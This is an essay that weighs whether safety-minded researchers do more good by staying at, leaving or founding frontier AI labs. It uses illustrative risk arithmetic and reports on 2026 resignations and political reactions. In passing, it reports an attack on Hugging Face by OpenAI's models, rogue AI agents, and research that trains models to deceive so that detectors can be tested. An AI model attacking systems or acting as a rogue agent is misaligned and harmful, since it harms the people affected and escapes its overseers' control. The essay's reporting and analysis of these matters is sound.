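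Researchers who leave a lab must still keep its confidential information secret, such as code, model weights, and unpublished training methods and results. They are free to use their general skills and published work elsewhere. Much of what makes an experienced researcher valuable falls between these categories, including a sense of which ideas are dead ends. Researchers can't unlearn that, and a former employer would struggle to prove that it had influenced a decision at the new one.

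The law treats a secret safety technique the same way as a secret method for training a stronger model. Someone who leaves Lab A hoping to make Lab B safer therefore needs Lab A's permission to share the technique, or has to persuade Lab A to publish it first. A researcher planning a move could reasonably spend their last few months getting their safety work published.

A lab that suspects a leak can sue both the researcher and the new employer. Apple is suing OpenAI, where more than 400 former Apple employees now work. According to Axios, Apple alleges that OpenAI used Apple's internal codenames to get confidential information out of job candidates. If that is true, the leak began in job interviews, so candidates who want to stay within the law need to be careful well before they resign.

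Some American states let employers block a move on the grounds that the person would inevitably disclose secrets in the new job. California's courts have rejected this doctrine. *Trade Secrets* (2018) compared inventors in states that strengthened the doctrine with inventors elsewhere and found that innovation suffered. The results fit the explanation that inventors had less reason to show other employers how good they were. Surprisingly, the study found no sign that innovation suffered because fewer people moved and combined ideas.

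Fosfuri and Rønde thought that some protection of trade secrets would always raise firms' profits, but that too much might stop knowledge from spreading. In the 2003 version of their paper, they are more favourable to strong protection and conclude that punitive damages usually help firms and don't prevent spillovers. A rival can still hire the person if the knowledge is worth more than the damages.

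### A rival, an independent body or a new lab

Moving to a rival has the largest direct effect on who wins, because the rival gains what the first lab loses. It makes the most sense for someone who is confident that the rival is more careful, or who expects to make a careless rival safer.

Moving to an independent body affects the race about half as much as moving to a rival lab, because Lab A loses the work but no competitor gains it. Work done there can also reduce the risk at every lab. If two labs are equally likely to reach the breakthrough first, a testing method that cuts the conditional risk by one point at both is worth as much as a private technique that cuts it by two points at one. The researcher can still judge which tests a lab could easily game, even though confidentiality limits what they can tell their new colleagues.

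Frazier (2026) argues in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* that when labs hire away professors and students, society risks losing the expertise it needs to govern what those labs build. Someone with recent experience at a frontier lab may therefore be especially valuable outside one.

The move can be hard, though. 张's article about professors leaving for AI companies, *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头*, quotes the Berkeley computer scientist Joey Gonzalez, who expects most colleagues who have joined a lab on academic leave to stay in industry because its computing power is so hard to give up. A researcher who plans to spend two years at a lab and then move to a university or a testing organisation has reason to take that seriously.

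The third destination is a new lab, which may take Lab A's staff without strengthening Lab B but adds another competitor.

### The founding of Anthropic

Anthropic is the most important example of a lab founded by people worried about safety. Contrary Research lists among its founders Dario Amodei, OpenAI's former vice-president of research, and Daniela Amodei, OpenAI's former vice-president of safety and policy. Fortune (2025) reports that the group worried that OpenAI was scaling up its technology quickly without sufficient safeguards.

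Dario Amodei has called Anthropic's strategy a "race to the top". A safety-minded lab at the frontier can study the most powerful models directly, and if it shows that a lab can be careful and still succeed commercially, competitors come under pressure to copy its practices. The best evidence for this is the apparent influence of Anthropic's responsible scaling policy on other labs. Anthropic has also said that it trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, months before ChatGPT set off the commercial race, and used it for safety research instead of releasing it.

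Critics reply that the founders turned a disagreement inside one lab into competition between two. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' result on fragmentation supports them, and Gan also finds that each lab races harder when there are more labs. But both models may understate the effect, because Anthropic attracted new resources as well as taking a share of existing ones. According to Mowshowitz, it has raised $141 billion and committed to buy roughly $800 billion of computing power. Some of that would have gone to other labs, but surely not all of it.

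Suppose two labs are equally likely to win, and each carries a 20% risk of disaster if it does. A third lab enters with a risk of 15% and the same chance of winning as the others, which lowers the average risk to 18.3%. If the other two copy some of its practices and their risk falls to 19%, the average falls to 17.7%. That is 2.3 percentage points lower than before the third lab entered, so the case for the new lab depends on the extra competition raising everyone's risk by less than that. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, adding a third team raised the chance of disaster by 6 or 12 points, depending on what the teams knew, but no team in the model was inherently more careful than the others.

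If Anthropic's founders had stayed at OpenAI, OpenAI might have had a longer lead and more people who wanted to use that lead to be cautious. But the founders reportedly left because they didn't trust OpenAI to be cautious, and a longer lead helps only if the lab uses it that way. Google DeepMind was also already competing, so there would have been a race even without Anthropic.

Anthropic's more recent behaviour gives the critics a stronger case. Mowshowitz reads the filing as a plan to achieve recursive self-improvement, which Anthropic believes it needs to keep up with rivals. Anthropic also won't slow down on its own. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes a trillion-dollar public company losing allies in the safety movement that helped create it.

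With its money and talent, Anthropic has very likely sped up the race. It is much less clear whether it has lowered the conditional risk enough to make up for that. The answer may depend mainly on what Anthropic does if it gets ahead.

Repeating the experiment now would be much harder. David Silver, who led some of DeepMind's best-known work, raised $1.1 billion to start Ineffable Intelligence in 2026, a huge amount for a new company but less than 0.2% of Anthropic's computing commitments. New labs also struggle to keep their people because they can't match the cash that established companies pay and their shares look riskier, according to Fortune (2026). Axios reports that four co-founders of Thinking Machines, a start-up led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, left within a year. One of them, Lilian Weng, reportedly returned to OpenAI to work on recursive self-improvement.

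A founder could avoid some of these problems by building something different. *Pathways to AGI* gives the example of AMI Labs, which Yann LeCun founded to develop an alternative to scaling up today's language models. A lab like that competes less directly for the breakthrough other labs are pursuing. But it would also have less influence over how the leading labs behave, and that influence was the main reason for founding a careful competitor.

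## What a safety-minded employee can change by staying

Few people can found a lab, so most researchers who worry about AI risk have to act through a company that somebody else runs. Those who stay can study the company's strongest models, talk to the managers who decide when to release them, and help write its safety rules, but they can't make anyone take their advice.

### What access to a lab makes possible

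Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, described several ways to reduce risk from inside a lab in a July 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin. He is married to Anthropic's president and says he isn't neutral.

An employee who stays can help most directly by doing safety research on the strongest models. Karnofsky says that alignment research used to be mostly theory but now gives measurable results. For example, researchers can deliberately train a model to be deceptive and check whether a proposed test detects the deception. Outsiders can do this too, but usually on weaker models, and a test that detects deception in last year's model may miss it in the one a lab is about to release.

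Staff can also look for precautions so cheap and easy to adopt that the company has little reason to refuse them. Karnofsky compares this to farm animal welfare, where many advocates used to hand out leaflets promoting veganism. They had far more success when they asked grocers and fast-food chains to buy only cage-free eggs. Some companies soon agreed, others followed, and he thinks about half of the pledges or more have held. The campaign worked because the change was cheap and did animals some good, but someone first had to identify such a change. At a lab, an employee who knows what would get in colleagues' way is often best placed to do that.

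Other labs can copy a precaution that is easy to adopt, as they apparently did with Anthropic's responsible scaling policy, and regulators can later make it compulsory. But Karnofsky doesn't think easy measures can make the risk low without government policy. Delaying a model sets a company back, and a company racing its competitors will resist delay more than any other precaution.

Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* explains that managers who share an employee's values but underestimate a danger may be grateful for evidence of it. If managers care less about the danger than staff do, staff have to bargain, for instance by threatening to quit. Staff who know the subject can then ask for the measures that reduce risk most relative to what the company gives up, and check that the company keeps its word. If the employees applying pressure haven't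 thought much about the subject, the company will probably do whatever appeases them with the least sacrifice.

Employees can sometimes warn the public without resigning. Evan Hubinger and others still at Anthropic endorsed Jacob Coxon's warning, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (2026). But in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), Benton doubts that politicians will act while nobody outside the companies can see what is happening at the frontier. He left for METR to help outsiders see it.

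A safety researcher's most valuable months may also be the last ones before the breakthrough. Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, hopes for a global pause but wants a backup plan. In that plan, the careful labs stop together just short of superintelligence and spend their lead over less careful rivals on alignment research, using their most advanced models to help. They release the result only when a rival is about to overtake them. How well they use those months depends on how good their safety teams are, so Alexander opposes the view that everyone worried should quit now. (SURA stands for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness".)

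*Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) objects that the plan first requires the careful labs to go as fast as they can, which people who don't worry about safety also want. The plan also depends on a company stopping just when carrying on would be most profitable. Labs A and B are level, so they would have a lead to use only if both stopped and everyone else was behind.

### The safety researcher at Lab A

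Suppose Lab A's 100 safety researchers together cut its conditional risk from 25% to 20%. (All figures for the two labs are illustrative.) The average reduction is 0.05 percentage points per researcher.

If one of them leaves and is as easy to replace as the ordinary capabilities researcher, Lab A loses 40% of that person's work for the year, which raises the risk if Lab A wins by 0.02 percentage points. Lab A has a 50% chance of winning, so the overall risk rises by 0.01 percentage points, or 1 in 10,000. If the post stays empty for nine months, as in the earlier safety example, the overall risk rises by 0.022 percentage points.

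If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive, reducing its probability by one in 10,000 saves 800,000 lives in expectation. That reduction is also 50 times the one an ordinary capabilities researcher achieved by making the safer lab more likely to win.

The true figure may well be lower, because an additional researcher contributes less than the average researcher's share, in safety work as in capabilities work. The table assumes the same diminishing returns for safety work as before, so the total reduction in risk is proportional to the number of staff raised to the power of 0.4.

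| Safety staff | Total cut in conditional risk (points) | Average per person | Lost if one person leaves and nobody takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.0 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| 50 | 3.8 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 200 | 6.6 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

With 100 staff, one additional researcher changes the probability by 0.02 percentage points rather than 0.05. Allowing for replacement and the chance that Lab B wins reduces this to 0.004 percentage points, or 1 in 25,000.

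The researcher's contribution could be even smaller if the lab limits how much inconvenience it will accept for safety. If managers allow two weeks of safety testing per release and the team already has two weeks' worth of good tests, a new test has to replace an old one. The researcher who invented the new test then adds only the difference in value between the two.

However, these figures cover only research, not influence. Suppose that staying gives the researcher a 1% chance of persuading Lab A to adopt a precaution it would otherwise skip, and that the precaution cuts conditional risk by one point. Staying then lowers overall risk by an expected 0.005 points, or 0.01 if Lab B copies the precaution. For somebody on a large team, a small chance of changing one decision could reduce risk more than a year of research.

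### A few people at a careless company

In the table, a researcher on a team of ten is worth about four times as much as one on a team of 100. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research makes a similar argument in *Ten people on the inside* (2025). He imagines a company that pays lip service to AI risk and employs ten people who are seriously worried about losing control of its models. They have little political capital, but the company lets its staff do much as they like. As long as their precautions require few resources and don't slow others down, leaving them alone is easier than firing them.

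Shlegeris thinks ten safety-minded employees could substantially reduce the danger from their company, especially if outside researchers did some of the work for them. He usually advises against leaving a company with very few safety staff, though his advice depends on the person's skills. He thinks an extra person at Anthropic adds much less to the company's own precautions, because many people there would already try to put reasonable ones in place. Anthropic might still be a good place to do research that other labs can use.

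Several people who replied to Shlegeris thought he had overestimated what the ten employees could do. He imagined them getting 3% of the company's computing power. Their share of its roughly one thousand researchers would suggest 1%, and one commenter guessed 0.3% because the company would value their work less than its other research. The same commenter, drawing on experience at Google, thought almost every useful precaution disrupts other people's work, since even finding out what another team is doing means interrupting it.

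The company could also stop hiring people who worry about safety, or move its most important project to a small trusted group. Ten safety researchers picked at random probably wouldn't include anyone good at office politics.

These objections matter because the small team's fourfold advantage disappears if the careless company adopts its safety staff's proposals at only a quarter of the careful company's rate. By June 2026, Redwood Research had published second thoughts from Shlegeris himself. He still expected a few insiders to be useful with techniques that demand little of the company, but he had become keener on pushing companies to make bigger sacrifices for safety.

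### Carlsmith's reasons for joining Anthropic

Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy after about seven years, much of it spent researching AI risk, and joined Anthropic, the kind of lab where Shlegeris expects an extra person to matter less. He went there to help write the document that sets out how Claude should behave. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025), he puts the chance that this technology destroys humanity's future in double digits. He thinks that no company has an adequate plan for superintelligence, and that a wiser world wouldn't let any of them build it yet. He wasn't sure he was making the right decision, and he discussed the objections to it publicly.

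One objection to the job itself is that most of the danger may come from models that disobey their instructions, in which case better instructions won't help much. Carlsmith partly agrees, but replies that an obedient model could still do terrible harm if its instructions were badly written, and that the instructions also affect how easily people could misuse AI to seize power. This is a good case that the work is useful, but whether it is the best use of his time depends on his alternatives, which he chose not to discuss.

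He also thinks Anthropic does more good than harm, because a frontier company can do things that outsiders can't, such as sharing alarming findings about its own models, and Anthropic is unusually likely to do them. But he distrusts any prediction that it will do the right thing when that would badly hurt its business, and those are the decisions that matter most. He feels worse about a world without Anthropic, though he admits that the comparison should include whatever its staff would be doing instead.

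Carlsmith adds that he could do good at Anthropic even if the company were harmful overall. This is the stronger reply. It distinguishes an employee's effect from the employer's, as does MacAskill's example of the petrochemical engineer.

People who prioritize capability restraint (deliberately slowing or halting the growth of AI capabilities by agreement or law) often think the work belongs outside the labs, which have strong incentives to resist it. Carlsmith also supports restraint, but he argues that most versions of it only gain time, which somebody has to use to make AI safe, and that a lab can help by publishing evidence of danger. One commenter replied that he had ignored the obvious alternative of working for an international treaty as a lobbyist or diplomat. That's a fair point, since Carlsmith has a talent for public argument that few safety researchers share and that would be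 useful in that work.

He mostly concedes that Anthropic already employs too large a share of the people who work on AI safety, but argues that this particular job suits him better there than anywhere else. Someone with more ordinary skills couldn't make that argument, and the diminishing returns shown in the table would apply to them.

Before joining, Carlsmith negotiated what he could say in public. He needs approval to write about his work at Anthropic, but can publish anything else if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. Other recruits could ask for the same terms, and they have most leverage before they sign. The weakness is that the company can veto his writing on the subject he will know best. He expects informal pressure and lack of time to limit him too, and says he would treat being unable to write enough as a strong reason to leave. (He also worries that his pay and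 his colleagues will bias him.)

Finally, his arrival might make people trust Anthropic more than they should. He published his reservations partly to prevent that, but they take 32 minutes to listen to, so many more people will probably know that he joined than know what he thinks of the company.

One reader called Carlsmith's post a full justification for not working at Anthropic that somehow reaches the opposite conclusion. Another thought he simply weighed the arguments differently. His deciding reason is his belief that some competitors would race whatever Anthropic did. Karnofsky similarly told Wiblin that he expected AI progress to slow only slightly if everyone who shared his worries left the industry. In Gan's model, by contrast, rivals slow down when one of three labs almost stops. If real competitors behaved like that, the case for helping Anthropic keep up would be much weaker.

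### Safety work that serves the company

Joe Rogero, who wrote the 2025 forum post advising software engineers against joining any lab, applied that advice to safety jobs too. Although he didn't expect labs to force safety researchers into capabilities work, he complained that most of the safety work labs do, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, either makes their models more useful or gives them an excuse to keep building bigger ones. Interpretability research might reveal ways to train models more efficiently, and engineers can use even a test for dangerous capabilities as a target to improve on.

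In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio accepts that people inside these companies have far more information and resources than the public. But he thinks their safety work isn't slowing the race enough, partly because it can conflict with the company's main goal of making the next model easier to ship.

Gan's figures allow a rough estimate of when Rogero would be right. Bringing the breakthrough forward by one day at all three labs would raise the chance of catastrophe by about 0.07 points, while losing a safety researcher would raise it by 0.04. So in that model, a safety researcher whose work speeds up the whole industry by more than about half a day does more harm than good. Most never speed it up by nearly that much, but whoever develops the next technique as useful as human feedback probably will. Their effect depends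 on how much sooner the technique arrives because of them, though, and someone else might have developed a popular idea only a few weeks later.

Halberstadt (2026) replies with a version of the replacement argument in *Stop boycotting alignment roles!*, saying that an equally good engineer who is indifferent to extinction would otherwise take the job, so it's better to have somebody there who steers towards research that might work on superintelligence. This argument is surely too pessimistic about who applies for safety jobs. It also assumes that employees can choose their projects. Remmelt Ellen points out in *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research* that managers can assign people work they never signed up for and fire those who refuse.

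Rogero is equally doubtful that insiders can change a lab's direction. They would have to reach an influential position without coming to share the company's outlook, then push against its financial incentives and survive the backlash. This is a strong argument against a junior engineer joining Lab A to slow it down, but a much weaker one against the lab's research leader staying, because the leader already has an influential position.

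Another charge is that safety staff make a company look more trustworthy than it is. Ellen calls this safety-washing, and argues that looking serious about safety helps labs recruit idealistic researchers, win over politicians and attract customers. One commenter extended the charge to 80,000 Hours, arguing that its reputation for doing good might improve the image of the labs whose jobs it advertises. 80,000 Hours had removed one listing after Ellen complained, but it defended advertising jobs at labs, including some outside safety.

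Another commenter argued that the safety-washing would continue without any one recruit, but less effectively. This is a concern for a well-known researcher, because the trust their reputation brings the company may be harder for a successor to replace than their work. Publishing reservations, as Carlsmith did, reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

### Decisions that staff did and did not change

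The public record gives only modest support to the hope that safety staff can change what a lab does. OpenAI promised its "superalignment" team a fifth of the computing power it had secured at the time, spread over four years, and then withdrew the promise. Anthropic employs many more people who worry about catastrophe, but it too removed a pledge to halt development of its models if it could not control their risks, according to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026). Karnofsky had given his optimistic account of the company the year before.

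Carlsmith mentions a smaller retreat, in which Anthropic relaxed its security requirements so that they no longer covered theft by employees with access to a model's weights. He hadn't studied the change and thought it might be reasonable, but he took it as a sign that voluntary policies guarantee little once competition gets fierce.

Two lab decisions are encouraging. Anthropic stopped using secret agreements that barred departing staff from criticising it, and no longer enforces the old ones. OpenAI scrapped a model called Astra 6.1 in September 2026, according to a headline in the publication Transformer. Safety staff would like to be able to cause decisions like that, but the cancellation doesn't prove that they did.

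The clearest example of staff overturning a decision at a frontier lab came in 2023, when OpenAI's employees threatened to leave for Microsoft and Sam Altman returned as chief executive within days. They were not asking for more precautions. Employees can evidently have enormous power when nearly all of them want the same thing and can credibly threaten to leave together. Safety staff have much less power because they are a small minority and often disagree with each other.

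This record probably understates the influence of safety-minded employees, because the news covers a company dropping a pledge but not one quietly lengthening a test at an employee's request. Someone at the lab can count these unreported successes, and should give more weight to those that required the company to give something up.

### Voice, exit and the loss of internal critics

The economist Albert Hirschman gave the standard account of this choice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). When an organisation gets worse, its customers or members can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. Managers learn that something is wrong when people leave, but they can find out what it is from those who stay and complain.

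Hirschman started by asking why the Nigerian railways performed badly even though they were losing customers to lorries, since economists would expect competition to force an improvement. The railways could rely on public money, so losing customers didn't hurt them much. The customers they lost were also the ones who cared most about good service and would have complained loudest.

The same thing can happen at a lab. The people who worry most about safety are likely to leave first, and each departure lowers the average level of concern. Colleagues who were almost ready to object now have fewer allies, so some of them leave too or stop arguing. The lab loses little labour if it can hire replacements, and it may not suffer commercially either while investors are willing to pay for growth.

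Suppose Lab A's managers will reconsider a release only if at least 20 of its 100 safety researchers object in writing, and 24 are worried enough to do so. If the five most worried leave and their less worried replacements don't object, only 19 researchers object and the release goes ahead. Only the fifth departure changes the decision. Diminishing returns are therefore a poor guide to influence, because one more objector on a large team can matter a great deal or not at all.

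Hirschman didn't conclude that critics should always stay, because managers listen partly out of fear that the critic will leave, and someone who would never resign is easy to ignore. Loyalty, in his sense, is useful because it keeps people in place long enough to argue while still letting them threaten to leave. Halberstadt similarly recommends that anyone taking an alignment job state publicly in advance what would make them resign, and coordinate with colleagues if they do. This works only if the red lines are specific. Carlsmith says there may come a time when Anthropic should drop out of the race on its own, but a commenter asked what conditions would justify it, which his post had left vague.

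An organisation can also neutralise critics by giving them an accepted role. Hirschman's example was Lyndon Johnson's government, where this happened to officials who doubted the Vietnam War. The doubters could feel they had done their duty, and their colleagues could discount objections they had heard many times before. A safety team that comments on every release but never delays one may be in much the same position.

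Leaving an AI lab also differs from leaving a bad railway because a former employee still has to live with whatever the lab builds. Hirschman saw that this gives people a real reason to stay and prevent the worst. He also saw that this reason can trap them, because the worse the organisation becomes, the more important staying seems and the harder it gets to leave. Coxon's description of his former colleagues, which Bengio quotes, sounds much like this trap. They had accepted that the race would happen and concentrated on making their own work as safe as they could. In the example, a safety researcher who does that still contributes 0.004 points through research but gives up the 0.005 points from a chance of changing one of Lab A's decisions.

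## What leaving and speaking out can change

When an ordinary capabilities researcher leaves Lab A, the lab loses about 42 minutes of progress. (Figures for Labs A and B are still illustrative.) Nobody would notice a loss that small, so a resignation can change much only by influencing the colleagues, journalists and politicians who hear about it.

### The separate effects of a resignation

When a researcher resigns publicly, the lab loses some work, and outsiders learn that somebody with inside knowledge thought things were bad enough to leave. The researcher can then speak more freely and spend their time on other work. If the researcher instead leaves quietly for a university, the lab loses just as much work, but outsiders learn nothing. When a safety researcher leaves, the lost work makes the lab more dangerous, so leaving does good overall only if the other effects outweigh that harm.

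In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to forecast AI progress at OpenAI, says he resigned partly because he had lost confidence in the company and partly to speak more freely. Employees can speak publicly too, but the company may stop allowing interviews by someone who embarrasses it. Former employees don't need permission, although confidentiality still covers what they learned at work. Their inside knowledge goes out of date, but people may keep listening, as senators did when Kokotajlo testified two years after leaving in 2024.

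### Why giving up money makes a warning more credible

Economists call an action a costly signal if it is worth taking only for people who mean it. Suppose a public warning would earn a researcher $500,000 in book sales and speaking fees, and a researcher who sincerely believed it would also pay $3 million for people to hear it. If resigning costs $200,000, sincere and insincere researchers both come out ahead. If it costs $2 million, only the sincere ones do, so the public can rule out the cynical explanation. If it costs $4 million, nobody resigns, and their silence doesn't mean that the lab is safe. (These figures are made up, but some researchers' shares are worth far more than $4 million.)

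Kokotajlo's sacrifice came close to the middle case. He refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise OpenAI, which put nearly $2 million of his vested shares at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI backed down after press coverage, but his refusal was still a strong signal because he had been prepared to lose the money.

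A sacrifice is good evidence that a person is sincere but much weaker evidence that they are right. Someone can give up a fortune because of a mistaken belief, especially if everyone they work with shares it.

The public may learn less from repeated resignations than their number suggests. Suppose an outsider puts the chance that the labs are risking disaster at 10%, and thinks a protest resignation is twice as likely if they are. One resignation should raise the estimate to 18%, and five independent ones should raise it to 78%. But if the five read the same forecasts and talked each other into leaving, the last four resignations add little evidence, so the estimate should stay much closer to 18%.

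### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, announced his resignation from Anthropic on X on September 8, 2026. He had spent three years working on pretraining, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Pretraining is the first stage of building a model, in which it learns from huge amounts of data. Coxon said that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were racing towards self-improving superintelligence. According to Nolan, he said OpenAI's staff hadn't absorbed how much was at stake, while Anthropic's understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first".

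According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, the researcher thought the companies' safety work was inadequate given the pressure they were under, but he didn't call it fake. He also objected to private companies deciding alone whether to build such systems.

He revealed no documents or hidden accidents. In an interview with Mills (2026) in *Scoop*, he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but expected that a company under pressure to race would have to cut corners. His warning was therefore mostly a prediction, based on facts that were largely public already, including the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models.

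Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before his first shares would have vested. The timing makes the signal stronger, since someone who merely wanted a change would have waited. He told Mills that he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. This counters the common suspicion that AI companies warn of enormous danger to advertise how powerful their products are. But nobody has reported how much the Anthropic shares were worth, and he kept his shares in OpenAI. An investor in OpenAI might gain from bad publicity for Anthropic, though hardly from a warning against both companies.

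Most researchers who had left with public warnings had worked on safety, so a resignation by someone who built the models provided new information. In a TIME interview, which The Bhutanese reprinted as *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*, Coxon said he regretted his work on the models.

An outsider might still ask why thousands of Coxon's colleagues stayed if the danger was so clear. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied to the posts by saying that Coxon was right and that staff earnestly believed AI could kill everyone. Hubinger himself put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, said the most senior employees were the most worried.

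Hubinger's reply made it harder to assume that other people stayed because they felt safe. It also showed that an employee can say something very alarming and keep working on the problem. His job gave the statement an authority that a researcher with four months at the company lacked. But he was answering Coxon, so some of the statement's effect is due to the resignation.

Staff at other labs may have less freedom to speak. Coxon found that people discussed the risks openly at Anthropic but were more guarded at OpenAI, partly because OpenAI had more leaks.

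### The public response

Coxon's posts had 169 million views by September 13, according to the personal blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026). *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives lower figures for earlier warnings. When Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, saying that safety had taken second place to products, his post drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma's resignation from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about a million views in two days.

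So attention hasn't simply faded with repetition, although some people are tired of warnings. Forlini (2026), a Fortune reporter, began with "Another day, another doomsday AI post" and complained that Coxon hadn't explained what anybody should do. Coxon did tell TIME that, at a minimum, he wanted the leading companies to agree not to speed up recursive self-improvement.

Lichtenberg doubts that the difference lay in Coxon's argument, which more senior people had already made. By September, most Americans opposed having a data centre built near them, so a warning about the industry reached a much angrier public than Leike's had. He also mentions information cascades, in which people repeat a belief because others seem to hold it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so 169 million views are very weak evidence of whether Coxon is right.

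*One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (Lambert, 2026) adds that Coxon had arranged an exclusive story with The Wall Street Journal. Lambert suspects that Coxon also asked safety groups to help spread his posts. Kokotajlo happened to appear on Joe Rogan's podcast the same day. Lambert, an AI researcher, believes that Coxon was sincere but that staff at the leading labs, especially Anthropic, have lost touch with how other people see AI. He considers extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing and worries more about biological weapons and attacks on infrastructure.

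### What the resignation caused

Four days after Coxon resigned, Dario Amodei published his essay calling for a slowdown. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* that Amodei promised outside evaluators the same access as employees, so that the evaluators could check safety procedures and report incidents. Sam Altman made the same promise for OpenAI.

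Coxon's resignation may have affected when Amodei published his essay and how quickly Altman agreed, but there is little evidence that it changed what either of them wanted. Amodei said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, but he had held similar views for months. Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026) mentions that he had already called at Davos for regulation to slow the industry's leaders. In June, he proposed binding rules modelled on those for aircraft. Berkowitz also cautions that the essay wasn't necessarily a direct response to Coxon, and its main example of danger was the Hugging Face attack.

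Congress also mostly returned to existing ideas. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) describes senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressing for a vote on their 2025 bill to have the government assess advanced AI. In their letter, they cited rogue AI agents as the reason. Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte promoted their FRONTIER Act, which would require audits and transparency reports. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) had covered that act in July, more than six weeks before Coxon resigned.

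Opposition also came quickly. House Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would do nothing before a six-week recess, and President Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax. At a Senate hearing on September 30, Hawley proposed making companies liable for attacks by their agents. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes this position as at odds with much of his party. The FRONTIER Act had not become law by December 4, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*.

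The clearest direct effect was in New York, though lawmakers there also had other reasons to act. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reports that City Council Speaker Julie Menin asked Coxon to testify on October 5 as the council considered several AI bills. She also got Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to send representatives, after her office warned that it could subpoena them.

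Sharma's case suggests that a resignation alone wasn't enough to cause the political reaction. He left the same company with a similar warning seven months earlier, and politicians responded much less. The Hugging Face attack alone wasn't enough either, because it had been public since July. Coxon probably set off a reaction that had been building for months, and someone else might have done so if he hadn't.

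Replaceability applies to warnings as well as to work. Lichtenberg counts at least five prominent safety resignations or mass statements since May 2023, and the last three came within seven months. If Coxon had stayed, another resignation or statement would probably have come within a few months. His leaving may therefore have started the public argument a few months sooner, which is still valuable if the breakthrough is only two years away.

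The next person to resign probably won't get 169 million views. Suppose one public resignation in twenty gets wide attention, each of those raises the chance of a good AI law by two percentage points, and the law would cut the overall risk of catastrophe by one point. The average resignation then cuts that risk by 0.001 points. That is five times what an ordinary capabilities researcher at Lab A achieves by helping the safer lab win, but a ninth of what the safety researcher achieves by staying, counting both research and influence. These figures are guesses, and a researcher with an unusually credible story could have several times the effect.

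### Benton's move and Bengio's appeal

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August, before Coxon resigned, and chose to join METR. He had meant to explain his decision later, but Coxon's resignation made him do it sooner. The two men broadly agree about the danger, but the value of Benton's choice depends much less on publicity, because it may still be worthwhile if METR's tests improve and nobody ever hears of him.

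Benton thinks that even holding AI progress at its present pace could be a success, and that engineers could build the tools to do it. But he fears that an agreement among companies to slow down would break antitrust law. In the meantime, he wants them to disclose how fast their models are improving, report near-misses as well as accidents, and submit their safety plans to independent assessment. The promise of employee-level access makes people like him more useful outside a lab, because an evaluator who recently worked in one knows what to ask for.

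His move still set back Anthropic's safety work, by more than a day if Anthropic was as slow to replace him as Lab A was to replace its safety researcher. For the move to do more good than harm, METR has to turn his work into something that reduces the risk at several labs.

In October, Yoshua Bengio went further and urged everyone who truly prioritises safety to leave the frontier companies. He did not condemn those who stay, and granted that they have real reasons, above all their access to information and resources. He also acknowledged that chief executives face pressure from shareholders and competitors. But he rejected the argument that one company or country must build such AI first because the others would be worse. He thinks none of them is ready to build it safely.

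If he is right that the labs are all about equally unprepared, helping one of them win achieves nothing. That is a good reason for most capabilities researchers to leave, but a weaker one for safety researchers, whose work could make the winner better prepared. Even if that work falls far short of what is needed, it may do more good than what they could do elsewhere.

His appeal could do harm if only safety researchers answered it. In Gan's model, the harm from losing one safety researcher outweighs the benefit of losing more than 40 ordinary capabilities researchers. The labs would also lose the people most likely to object, as Hirschman feared.

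Bengio doesn't expect governments to regulate in time, which makes a resignation less useful as a message to politicians. His case therefore depends heavily on what people do after they leave. He suggests LawZero, the non-profit he founded to build AI that is safe by design, to which Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million. That is a large sum for a research institute, but about one four-thousandth of what Anthropic has committed to computing power. Bengio is recruiting for LawZero, though he says so openly.

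### Leaving together

One researcher leaving Lab A barely slows it, but a lab can't carry on without its staff. Research labour has a weight of 0.4 in the example, so about 1,650 of Lab A's 2,000 research staff (82%) would have to leave to halve its progress. If its managers would rather stop working on the breakthrough than carry on at half speed, that many departures would lead them to stop.

Each employee values a halt at b, whether or not they leave, and loses c by leaving, where b is greater than c. They could leave on their own, or sign a conditional pledge to leave only if at least 1,650 people sign. The table shows what one employee gets, depending on how many others do the same.

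| Others who leave or sign | Leave without a pledge | Sign the pledge | Do neither |
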